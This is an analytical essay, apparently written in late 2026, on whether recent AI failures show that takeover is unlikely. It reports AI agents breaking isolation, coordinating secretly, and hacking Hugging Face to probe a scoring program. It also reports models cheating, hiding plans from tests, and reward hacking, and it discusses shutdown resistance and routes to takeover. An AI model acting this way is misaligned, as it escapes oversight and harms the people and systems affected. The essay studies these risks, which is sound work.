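The best models mostly fail some new tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests agents on professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. The best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored exactly zero on the finance and legal tasks.

Like every launch score, the 12% is low partly by design, because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models could solve less than a fifth of the time. It also reflects refusals as well as inability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost points because their safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, sometimes stopped them from working on cybersecurity, biology and alignment. In cybersecurity, Meta's Muse was clearly the best model available to users, and Kan and colleagues stress that classifiers matter a lot when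 choosing a model. The zeros in law and finance are harder to explain away, although a zero on very hard tasks does not show whether the models came close.

METR's latest tests concern tasks that software cannot mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates the time-horizon measurements. It extends the original suite of mostly checkable programming tasks with tasks that would take people far longer, and with more open-ended ones that bear on whether AI could automate AI research.

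The exponential trend continued on the checkable tasks. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Yet the same article says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with its verdict that nothing was useful. The grades are probably the better guide, because that verdict wouldn't show any improvement short of the bar. Even so, "borderline" is a modest result after a year of very fast progress in mathematics, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

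A plausible cause of the difference is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A computer can easily score millions of attempts at a proof or a program, but the choice of a research direction is much harder to score because it may take years to prove good or bad. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar problem from a user's perspective in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, a fault he thought newer models no longer had.

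### Real research work and the benchmark trends

Technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed case that benchmarks give a misleading picture of real work in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He uses success rates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published for agents working inside the companies to calculate that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

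Forecasters had estimated METR time horizons from a model's general benchmark score. Naam finds that these estimates are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

Some of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its horizons use the time that a generally skilled programmer needs, and someone who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Dividing 33 by ten, the largest correction this allows, leaves a factor of about three. Most of the remaining difference probably exists because, as Naam says, real work has vague goals, missing information and other people in it. In April, Lee (2026) made the same point about METR's tidy tasks in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

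A constant gap would only delay what the forecasts predict. A hundredfold gap closes in just under seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is growing. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November update behind much of his case, seems at first to contradict this. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose quickly, from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

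Both can be true. The time-horizon curve has two unknowns, *h* and *b*, so two success rates are enough to solve for them if one treats each group of tasks as lying in the middle of its range. The results are rough:

| | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 130 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend on benchmarks, but the 80% horizon hardly changes. This calculation extrapolates the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it is based on, so the exact minutes are unreliable, although the October figure agrees with Naam's. Agents seem to have become much better at occasionally completing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

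This supports Marcus's objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that a graph based on 50% success does not measure reliability. It is better evidence for the sceptics than the 12% on GDPx, because it concerns a weakness that has lasted through several generations of models. Marcus also noted that METR's graph covers only software tasks and does not show that a model could watch a new film and discuss the plot sensibly.

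The average success rate is also an imperfect measure of how much the agents improved. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to give them, and staff who trust an agent more may give it harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the average even if the agents stayed the same.

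### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace

Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, but METR reached a more alarming conclusion about Anthropic. Its researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November they reported that it was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

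The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to METR's figures, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR allows for a wider range because the confidence interval covers only some of the possible errors in the estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and models have been improving fastest on those. Growth may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later period look better. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in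 spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one of those inputs.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates in informal polls, and some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But they don't necessarily contradict the lower figure, because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, for instance because people were waiting for experiments to finish, the whole job would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time.

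The most important question is how long that limit will last, and the public cannot see the evidence on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

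Anthropic said that the missing material was confidential and could have helped competitors speed up their research. That may well be true, but the omission means that outsiders have to trust METR, which depends on the company for access, as critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complain. The report is reasonable evidence that progress on checkable tasks has sped up at one leading company, but weak evidence that the acceleration will continue or that judgement is improving at the same pace.

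### The record of alarmed forecasts

People who predict rapid progress also have a track record. Their best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability.

The *AI 2027* scenario looked too fast within months. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Another commenter pointed out that a curve from *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of 2025, and didn't see how any model would reach that. A third noted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench was 75%, while the scenario had predicted 85% by the end of that month.

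The commenters were right to expect a delay, but it was shorter than they thought. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached a four-hour time horizon at 80% success in early 2026, only a few months late. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which Mowshowitz argues puts events several months ahead of the scenario.

On other measures, real progress is far behind the scenario. Naam says that in its fast version, AI would by now be completing programming tasks that take people months. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's index, that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. On the companies' own research tasks, Naam says the scenario overestimated AI by more than a hundredfold. So *AI 2027* predicted benchmark results fairly well up to early 2026 but predicted real work badly. The deadline for its central prediction is still a year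 away.

METR's November report made several forecasters more worried. Kokotajlo now says the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, seems to be coming in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people, or someone or something will overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls the six-month timeline an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years.

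Mowshowitz is alarmed himself, but he thinks some other alarmed people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he gives a little under a 50% chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027. He also asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying for months.

Forecasts like Christiano's are hard to grade because they give a probability rather than a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose one forecaster gave a 1% chance of disaster by May 2027 and another gave 10%. If no disaster happens, the first will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%. The ratio is only 1.1, so the result would barely favour the first forecaster. Telling them apart takes a long series of forecasts, and takeover can't happen several times.

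Readers can still judge the alarmed forecasters by the intermediate steps they predict, such as longer tasks and faster research. Their record on those steps since 2022 is better than that of Marcus's forecast of an AI winter, at least on benchmarks. But since 1958, people who promised human-level machines within a decade or two have repeatedly been wrong, and neither record is good enough to settle what happens next.

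### How much a failure today should change anyone's mind

A failed test can be good evidence that a system lacks an ability now. To know whether the ability is coming, one has to ask how likely the failure would be in both cases:

odds that it is coming after a failure = odds before × P(failure | coming) / P(failure | not coming)

Take an ability that a takeover might need, and ask whether AI will acquire it within ten years. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that someone starts at 50%. If the ability is ten years away or a little less, today's systems will probably fail the test anyway, so put the chance of failure at 90% if it is coming. If it is not coming, failure is certain. The new probability is

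0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

The failure has lowered the estimate by three points. So even a long list of embarrassing mistakes by current models is weak evidence about the next decade, because many of those mistakes would occur whether or not AI later causes takeover or disruption.

Now suppose instead that developers have greatly enlarged their systems and improved the training, and the same failure persists. If the ability was coming by this route, one would expect the failure to have gone by now, so put the chance that it persists at 30%. If the ability was not coming, put it at 95%, leaving a small chance that the test gives a false pass. Starting again from 50%,

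0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 24%

That is a real reason to revise a forecast. But if the failure had disappeared, the chances would have been 70% and 5%, and the estimate would have risen to 93%. A critic who counts failures that persist as evidence also has to count those that disappear, and many have disappeared over the last two years.

The formula also helps to sort the current evidence. GDPx is new, so its 12% is like the first case and should hardly change anyone's view. Poor dependability on short tasks and hallucination are closer to the second case, since both have persisted through repeated improvements. Judgement falls between the two, because models have gone from clearly bad to borderline in a year.

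Nobody knows the true likelihoods. A critic could say that 30% is too generous, and an enthusiast could say that the enlargement was not the kind that should have helped. Both would be more convincing if they wrote down, before the next generation of models, which failures they expected to persist.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, describes asking a conference panel to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a score of 80% or 90% on the Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50% to 60%. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, around the end of the two years or shortly afterwards. The panellist may have been strictly right, but anyone who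 took the answer to mean that such a score was far off would have been wrong.

### Whether there would be warning in time

People who want to put off dealing with the threat of takeover usually assume that they will see it coming. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that they may not, or may see it coming and still not act.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People looked to one another for a sign that something was wrong and saw none. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works more by making it socially acceptable to leave than by proving there is a fire. He doubts that any event in AI will do the same, because experts can always find a reason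 to say that human-level AI is decades away.

He adds that even the people closest to a discovery can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, and they flew two years later. Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, and plenty of inventors thought they were two years away and never succeeded. But the Wrights' case shows that an invention can be close even when experts aren't confident that it is.

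Events in 2026 have tested the argument a little. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and people reacted. OpenAI says that its staff's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that the growth sped up significantly after the attack. The METR report alarmed forecasters, but Naam looked at much the same evidence and told readers that superintelligence was not imminent. No single event has persuaded everyone, which is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted, but also what one would expect if the evidence were ambiguous.

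His argument is limited, because if calm experts, alarmed experts, failures and successes are all compatible with imminent danger, none of them is evidence for it. The absence of warning signs is uninformative only if they would be absent even when danger was near, and some would probably appear. Before an AI could run a research laboratory by itself, it should be able to complete day-long research tasks reliably, and OpenAI's agents can't. Success rates on real work would give better warning than any benchmark, if companies keep publishing them.

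The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which holds that there will be several chances to stop a dangerous system, depends even more on people noticing the danger in time. Suppose there are five checkpoints and a dangerous system has a 50% chance of getting past each. If the checkpoints were independent, it would get past all five about 3% of the time. But the same mistaken belief that the system is harmless could cause every checkpoint to fail, and then the risk would be close to 50%.

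The last checkpoint, switching the system off, is the most doubtful. Swoboda and colleagues give the standard argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, that staying in operation and gaining resources will usually help an AI reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. If an AI were far more capable than people, it might foresee their attempts to stop it. The argument applies to a system that pursues goals with some consistency, so it will not persuade someone who agrees with Seymour that language models have no goals. But if the argument is right, most of the useful checkpoints come before such a system exists.

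Faster research would also bring the checkpoints closer together. If the pace doubled, the time between the first clear sign of a problem and a dangerous model would shrink from 12 months to about six, and governments would not write laws any faster. Measurement is also becoming less dependable. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from five to 66. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". If later models also cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, people watching for a warning may be unable to recognize it.

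Mark MacCarthy's *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (Brookings Institution, 2025) treats the danger as uncertain and not imminent, but argues that work on keeping advanced AI under control should begin before it is needed. That seems sensible if safeguards take years to develop, whoever is right about 2027. The proposal's weakness is that "preparing" can mean very little. A government could fund a few studies and call it preparation while companies went on building AI.

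One way to prepare is to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research, which would help both sides find out whether they are wrong. OpenAI supports such a requirement. So does Naam, who is much less worried and criticises Anthropic for withholding its evidence. For now, the companies decide what outsiders may see. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but it can withdraw the offer.

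## Which abilities an AI takeover would need

Recognizing a dangerous AI system in advance requires knowing which abilities to look for. According to premise 3 of the argument from failure, a takeover would require the abilities that AI's failures show it lacks. Many of the best-known failures don't involve abilities a takeover would need, but a few do.

### Uneven abilities

AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that people find no harder. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as warning that leading systems "may excel at some difficult tasks while failing at other, simpler ones".

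Among people, abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly plan a weekend trip, and someone who can't count the letters in a word probably can't write software. Such inferences are unsafe with AI. A model that miscounts letters may still be able to break into a computer, and one that succeeds in mathematics may be unable to run a conspiracy.

A takeover could also happen by several routes, each needing a different combination of abilities, so the failures that count most are those that affect every route. For example, an AI might get into a power company's network by exploiting a software flaw or by talking an employee into giving up a password. A critic who is 90% sure that AI can't do the first and 90% sure that it can't do the second should be only 81% sure that both routes are closed, if the two judgements are independent. But if both routes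 need an AI that can stick to a plan for weeks, a critic who is 90% sure that AI can't do that can be 90% sure that both are closed.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes cases in which people passively give up control from cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. In the passive case, an AI only has to be useful enough for people to keep handing it decisions. The requirements below apply to the active case.

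| Requirement | Must the AI have it? | Who or what else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Long planning | Yes, at least for the overall plan | People or other agents could handle the parts |
| Acting without permission | Yes | Nobody, since an AI that seizes power on a person's orders is a case of misuse |
| Cyber-attack | No, if it can get access another way | Hired hackers, or an operator who has already granted access |
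| Persuasion | No, if it can hack or pay | Human go-betweens |
| Copying itself | Only to survive a shutdown | Operators, who already run many copies |
| Physical reach | No, but something must keep its hardware running | Workers, and machines that computers control |
| Goals that conflict with ours | Yes, for as long as the attempt lasts | A badly designed instruction or reward |

### Attacks on computer networks

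An AI that could break into computers could obtain money, computing power and other people's secrets. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

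Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which represents the kind of system that runs industrial machinery, but a newer version of the same model soon succeeded. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an update from May, reports that the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

These tests were easier than a real attack. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

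The lack of defenders matters because it means failed attempts have no consequences. Suppose a takeover required an AI to capture ten such networks in a row, and one failure would alert people who could stop it. An AI with a 60% chance of success on each network would capture all ten about 0.6% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would do so about 60% of the time. Unreliability is therefore a much greater obstacle to takeover than to misuse, where attackers can often try again. This is the critics' best argument about takeover, and agents' unreliability on real research work gives it some support.

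But AI can be unreliable at one kind of work and dependable at another. Besides the networks, AISI has a set of narrower hacking tasks, and it estimates that six of them would take a human expert more than eight hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had restricted how much text the model could process. Six tasks are a small sample, and experts estimated most of the completion times rather than measuring them. Still, an agent that often fails at a two-hour research task at OpenAI may be quite dependable at breaking into an undefended computer.

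An AI might not need to hack, because companies give agents passwords and access to their systems so that the agents can do useful work. An agent with an administrator's access could do a great deal of damage.

### The Hugging Face incident

AISI instructed its models to attack, but a takeover would need a system that acts without permission. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents did this during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's incident report, published in August, says that OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them.

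METR investigated independently and published its findings the same month. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

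The columnist at TechCentral.ie attributes the same events to bad security. He thinks people mistook a simulation of thought that copied hacker games for a mob of malign intelligences. He blames the sandbox and the poor protection of servers everywhere, and asks why there was no air gap (complete physical separation from outside networks).

The two readings are compatible, because the agents could get out through bad security while doing what METR describes. Even if they were only imitating hackers, they did it well enough to break into a real company. An air gap would probably have prevented the attack, as the columnist says. But he also describes information security as appalling throughout industry, so a more dangerous system would find plenty of other weak targets.

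Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes a more general version of the sceptical case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. According to Georgia Tech, he argues that AI always works towards a goal that people have given it or trained it to pursue, and that when it seems to disobey, it does so because its instructions are inconsistent. His example is a boat-racing video game in which an AI could score more points by circling the course than by winning the race, and did so. He argues that this was a glitch in the reward, and that programmers can fix such faults by reprogramming the machine.

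His diagnosis fits the Hugging Face incident fairly well, since the agents were apparently pursuing a score. His remedy depends on people noticing the fault while they still control the machine. In the boat race they could watch the screen, but in July OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack had ended. A more capable agent can do more harm before anyone corrects the reward.

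The incident is strong evidence that agents can act without permission and coordinate in large numbers, but much weaker evidence that they could take over. The agents had the modest aim of finding out how a scoring program works, and OpenAI regained control.

### Copies and long plans

In many takeover stories, an AI copies itself across the internet. A language model is a set of files, so anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run another copy. To copy itself without help, an AI would have to get its own files, which its maker normally guards, and find computers that can run them. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, so they can't run on a hijacked home computer as an ordinary virus can.

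An AI may not need to copy itself to become numerous, because its operator already runs many copies. OpenAI, for example, was running all 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident. Unauthorised copies would mainly help an AI survive if people switched off the original. Failure to self-replicate is therefore an obstacle to a takeover that people try to reverse, but not to the break-in that might begin one.

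The ability to carry out a long plan is harder for an AI to do without. Taking control of something important and keeping it would probably take weeks or months, and the AI would have to change its plan as people reacted. Agents can already work for days on mathematical proofs, with software checking every step. Hacking also gives quick feedback, since a password either works or doesn't. Agents have done worst on work without such feedback, and winning over a ministry would be work of that kind.

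An AI could divide a long plan into short tasks and give them to people or other agents, but something would still have to track the whole plan and notice when part of it failed. If a person did that, it would be a human coup assisted by AI, which is frightening but is not an AI takeover.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants that compared AI models with people who are unusually good at changing minds. In the experiments on political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for it. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

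The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it another 4.6 points. Many of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching reduced the AI's lead, but the AI remained more persuasive.

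The AI seems to have beaten the debaters by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, whereas the debaters spent about a minute and a half writing 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The groups of persuaders that made more checkable claims also changed opinions more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. So hallucination, the failure critics cite most, does little to stop an AI from persuading people.

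In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The effects faded, however. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

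Moving a paid volunteer's opinion on a policy is also much easier than getting an engineer to hand over a password. An AI would need only a few helpers and could approach thousands of people, but each approach might expose it. Suppose that each person it contacts helps with probability *c*, reports it with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

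*c* / (*c* + *r*)

If 1% of people would help the AI and 5% would report it, its chance of finding a helper before being reported is about 17%. That chance reaches 50% only when helping is as common as reporting. These numbers are invented, and the formula holds only if a single report is enough to stop the AI, which depends on who receives it. Still, the example shows why being more persuasive than a debating champion might not be enough. An AI would also have to be discreet, which these experiments did not measure.

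### Electricity, chips and human hands

Several critics think that AI cannot take over because it has no body. The essay in Live Science points out that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, data centres, technicians and long supply chains. In most scenarios, people could stop a hostile machine by cutting its power or disconnecting it from the network. According to Georgia Tech, Mueller similarly thinks that an AI could not escape control unless it had robots to carry out its orders, a source of power and the infrastructure to maintain itself.

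*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, develops this objection furthest. People supply AI with everything it runs on. To do without them, an AI would need automated mining, shipping, chip-making, power stations and data-centre construction, and automated logistics to connect them. That is a long way off because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each major step towards it. Until then, Richards and colleagues argue, a superintelligence would presumably try to preserve humanity, because it would need people just as people need the plants that produce oxygen.

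This is a strong objection to the claim that AI will soon kill everyone. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI will take over, because rulers often depend on the people they rule. An occupying army may need local engineers to keep the power stations running, but the engineers are not in charge as a result. They would have power over the army only if enough of them could refuse to work at the same time and bear the consequences.

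The same is true of cutting the power, which works if people know which machines to switch off, agree to do it and can manage without them. A research laboratory can shut down an experiment easily, but people would hesitate to switch off a system that ran their country's banks and hospitals. The Live Science essay itself mentions WannaCry, a malicious program that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. WannaCry ran on computers that its victims powered and maintained. Running a large model this way would be much harder because it needs so many specialised chips, which is one of the more reassuring facts about current AI.

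An AI might also persuade or pay people to do its physical work. Richards and colleagues answer that society should treat manipulation like phishing, by training people and building software to detect it. That is good advice, but it does not show that manipulation would fail. Live Science calls influence over people the most likely way for an advanced AI to exert control.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI can achieve through people with minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety classifiers. The participants spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. They received training only in safety and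 in how to use the models.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI gave no significant advantage. The models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no benefit. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it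 is weaker evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

The result is also evidence against a scenario in which an AI takes over by recruiting amateurs to build something dangerous. But an AI that controlled a company's work orders could rely on people who already knew their jobs, such as the technicians in its own data centre. Those people might never learn where their instructions came from.

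Mueller adds that the laws of physics limit how large a machine can be and how much it can compute. These limits rule out an all-powerful AI, but to take over, an AI would only have to be stronger than the people who tried to stop it.

### Whether AI would have dangerous goals

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, finds gaps in every part of the standard argument for extinction risk from AI. As she reconstructs it, the argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be disastrous for people, and that such systems will be able to take control.

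"Goal-directed" can describe very different systems. A thermostat pushes a room towards a set temperature. A more extreme system with the same aim might rebuild the house, pay for research and found a mining empire to supply the materials. Only a system like the extreme one has a reason to seize resources. Grace thinks customers may prefer machines closer to the thermostat, because the extreme kind would have too many unwelcome side effects.

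She also says that if she were right, demand would be mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, like the early GPT models, rather than for systems that try to bring something about. Since 2022, the market has instead moved towards agents that companies train by rewarding results. This part of her argument has become weaker, but it has not failed, because today's agents are still a long way from the mining empire.

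Grace's point about time has held up better. An AI whose goals end with its current task has little reason to collect power for later, just as a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time raising money for better coaching. The Hugging Face agents seem to have had such short-term goals. Their apparent interest in the scoring program led to a break-in, but it gave them no obvious reason to keep control of Hugging Face afterward. An AI would need longer-term goals for that, and it might acquire them as companies train agents for longer projects. An AI could also do great harm without any goals of its own.

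Grace questions whether an AI's goals would be bad, comparing human values with human faces. Image generators learned from examples what faces look like, and they almost never leave out the nose. AI might learn human values equally well, rather than missing some vital element of what we care about, as people used to worry it would. But training can correct only the errors that someone or something detects. Anyone can spot a missing nose at once, whereas a plan for running an economy might look excellent to its human judges and still be terrible.

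### Whether intelligence is enough

Grace also doubts that greater intelligence would bring control. She imagines a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern person benefits from a society that shares and accumulates knowledge. Even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bomb. An AI somewhat cleverer than one person would therefore be no match for a whole society, especially if it could not own property and all its earnings went to the company that owned it.

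Grace herself notes that AI systems may be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. An operator can also run them in large groups, as OpenAI did in July. The objection is strong against a single isolated AI, however intelligent, but weakens as the number of agents grows. Its strength then depends on how much of the world's thinking AI does and for whom.

Grace then applies the standard argument to corporations. They also pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed us, but people mostly keep them under control. A defender of the argument can reply that corporations consist of people, who may refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Grace anticipates this and says that people who argue for AI risk must then state the difference explicitly. That is fair, and a practical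 test is to check how much of a company's staff an AI has replaced, since each replacement leaves fewer people who could refuse.

She also objects that taking over the universe would help with almost any goal, including finding romance, but would take so much effort that hardly anybody considers it. An AI with an ordinary goal is therefore unlikely to try unless it would find the attempt far easier than we would. But smaller steps, such as taking some extra computing power, are much easier, and several of them could add up to a loss of control.

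Defenders will have AI too. Grace argues that we should compare an AI agent with people who use the best available tools rather than people without them. AISI agrees that AI can strengthen defenders as well as attackers and says there is a critical window for building resilience. The advantage may go to whoever acts first, and organisations that have neglected routine security updates for years may be slow to adopt new defences.

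Despite her objections, Grace considers the risk "a reasonable concern", although she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. The gaps she identifies are good reasons to doubt a confident prediction of doom, but they do not show that a takeover is impossible.

### What stands in the way now

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives the broadest assessment. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This is slightly broader than takeover, since it includes cases that people could reverse. The Singapore Consensus cites the report for the view that evidence of the relevant abilities is growing, but that current abilities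 are still insufficient for a loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence to determine whether and how today's AI abilities and tendencies would scale up to a loss of control. It also notes that some models can tell a test from real use, and that some have learned to hide their plans while exploiting flaws in the tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use, so reassuring test results deserve less trust than they used to.

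The most important missing ability is acting dependably for weeks against people who are fighting back. Every active route to takeover needs it, and nobody else can supply all of it for the AI. AISI's networks had no defenders, and agents still fail too often at long, loosely defined work. AI also can't yet keep itself running without the cooperation of the people who own and maintain its hardware. And although agents have broken rules to complete a task, the Hugging Face incident does not show that they have a lasting aim of holding power. These are good reasons to think current systems will not take over. But none is known to reflect an inherent limit, and the first could weaken quickly if agents become more reliable.

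Most of the failures that critics cite involve abilities that an AI takeover would not require. To take over a network, an AI does not need to know an obscure person's birthday, solve the River Crossing puzzle without tools, avoid inventing legal citations or understand gravity as Newton did. Invented facts would spoil its plans only if the AI itself relied on them.

If people gradually handed control to an AI, it would avoid even the real obstacles to a takeover. It would not have to defeat anyone, because people would supply the electricity, passwords and permission it needed.

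## Harm and disruption from unreliable AI

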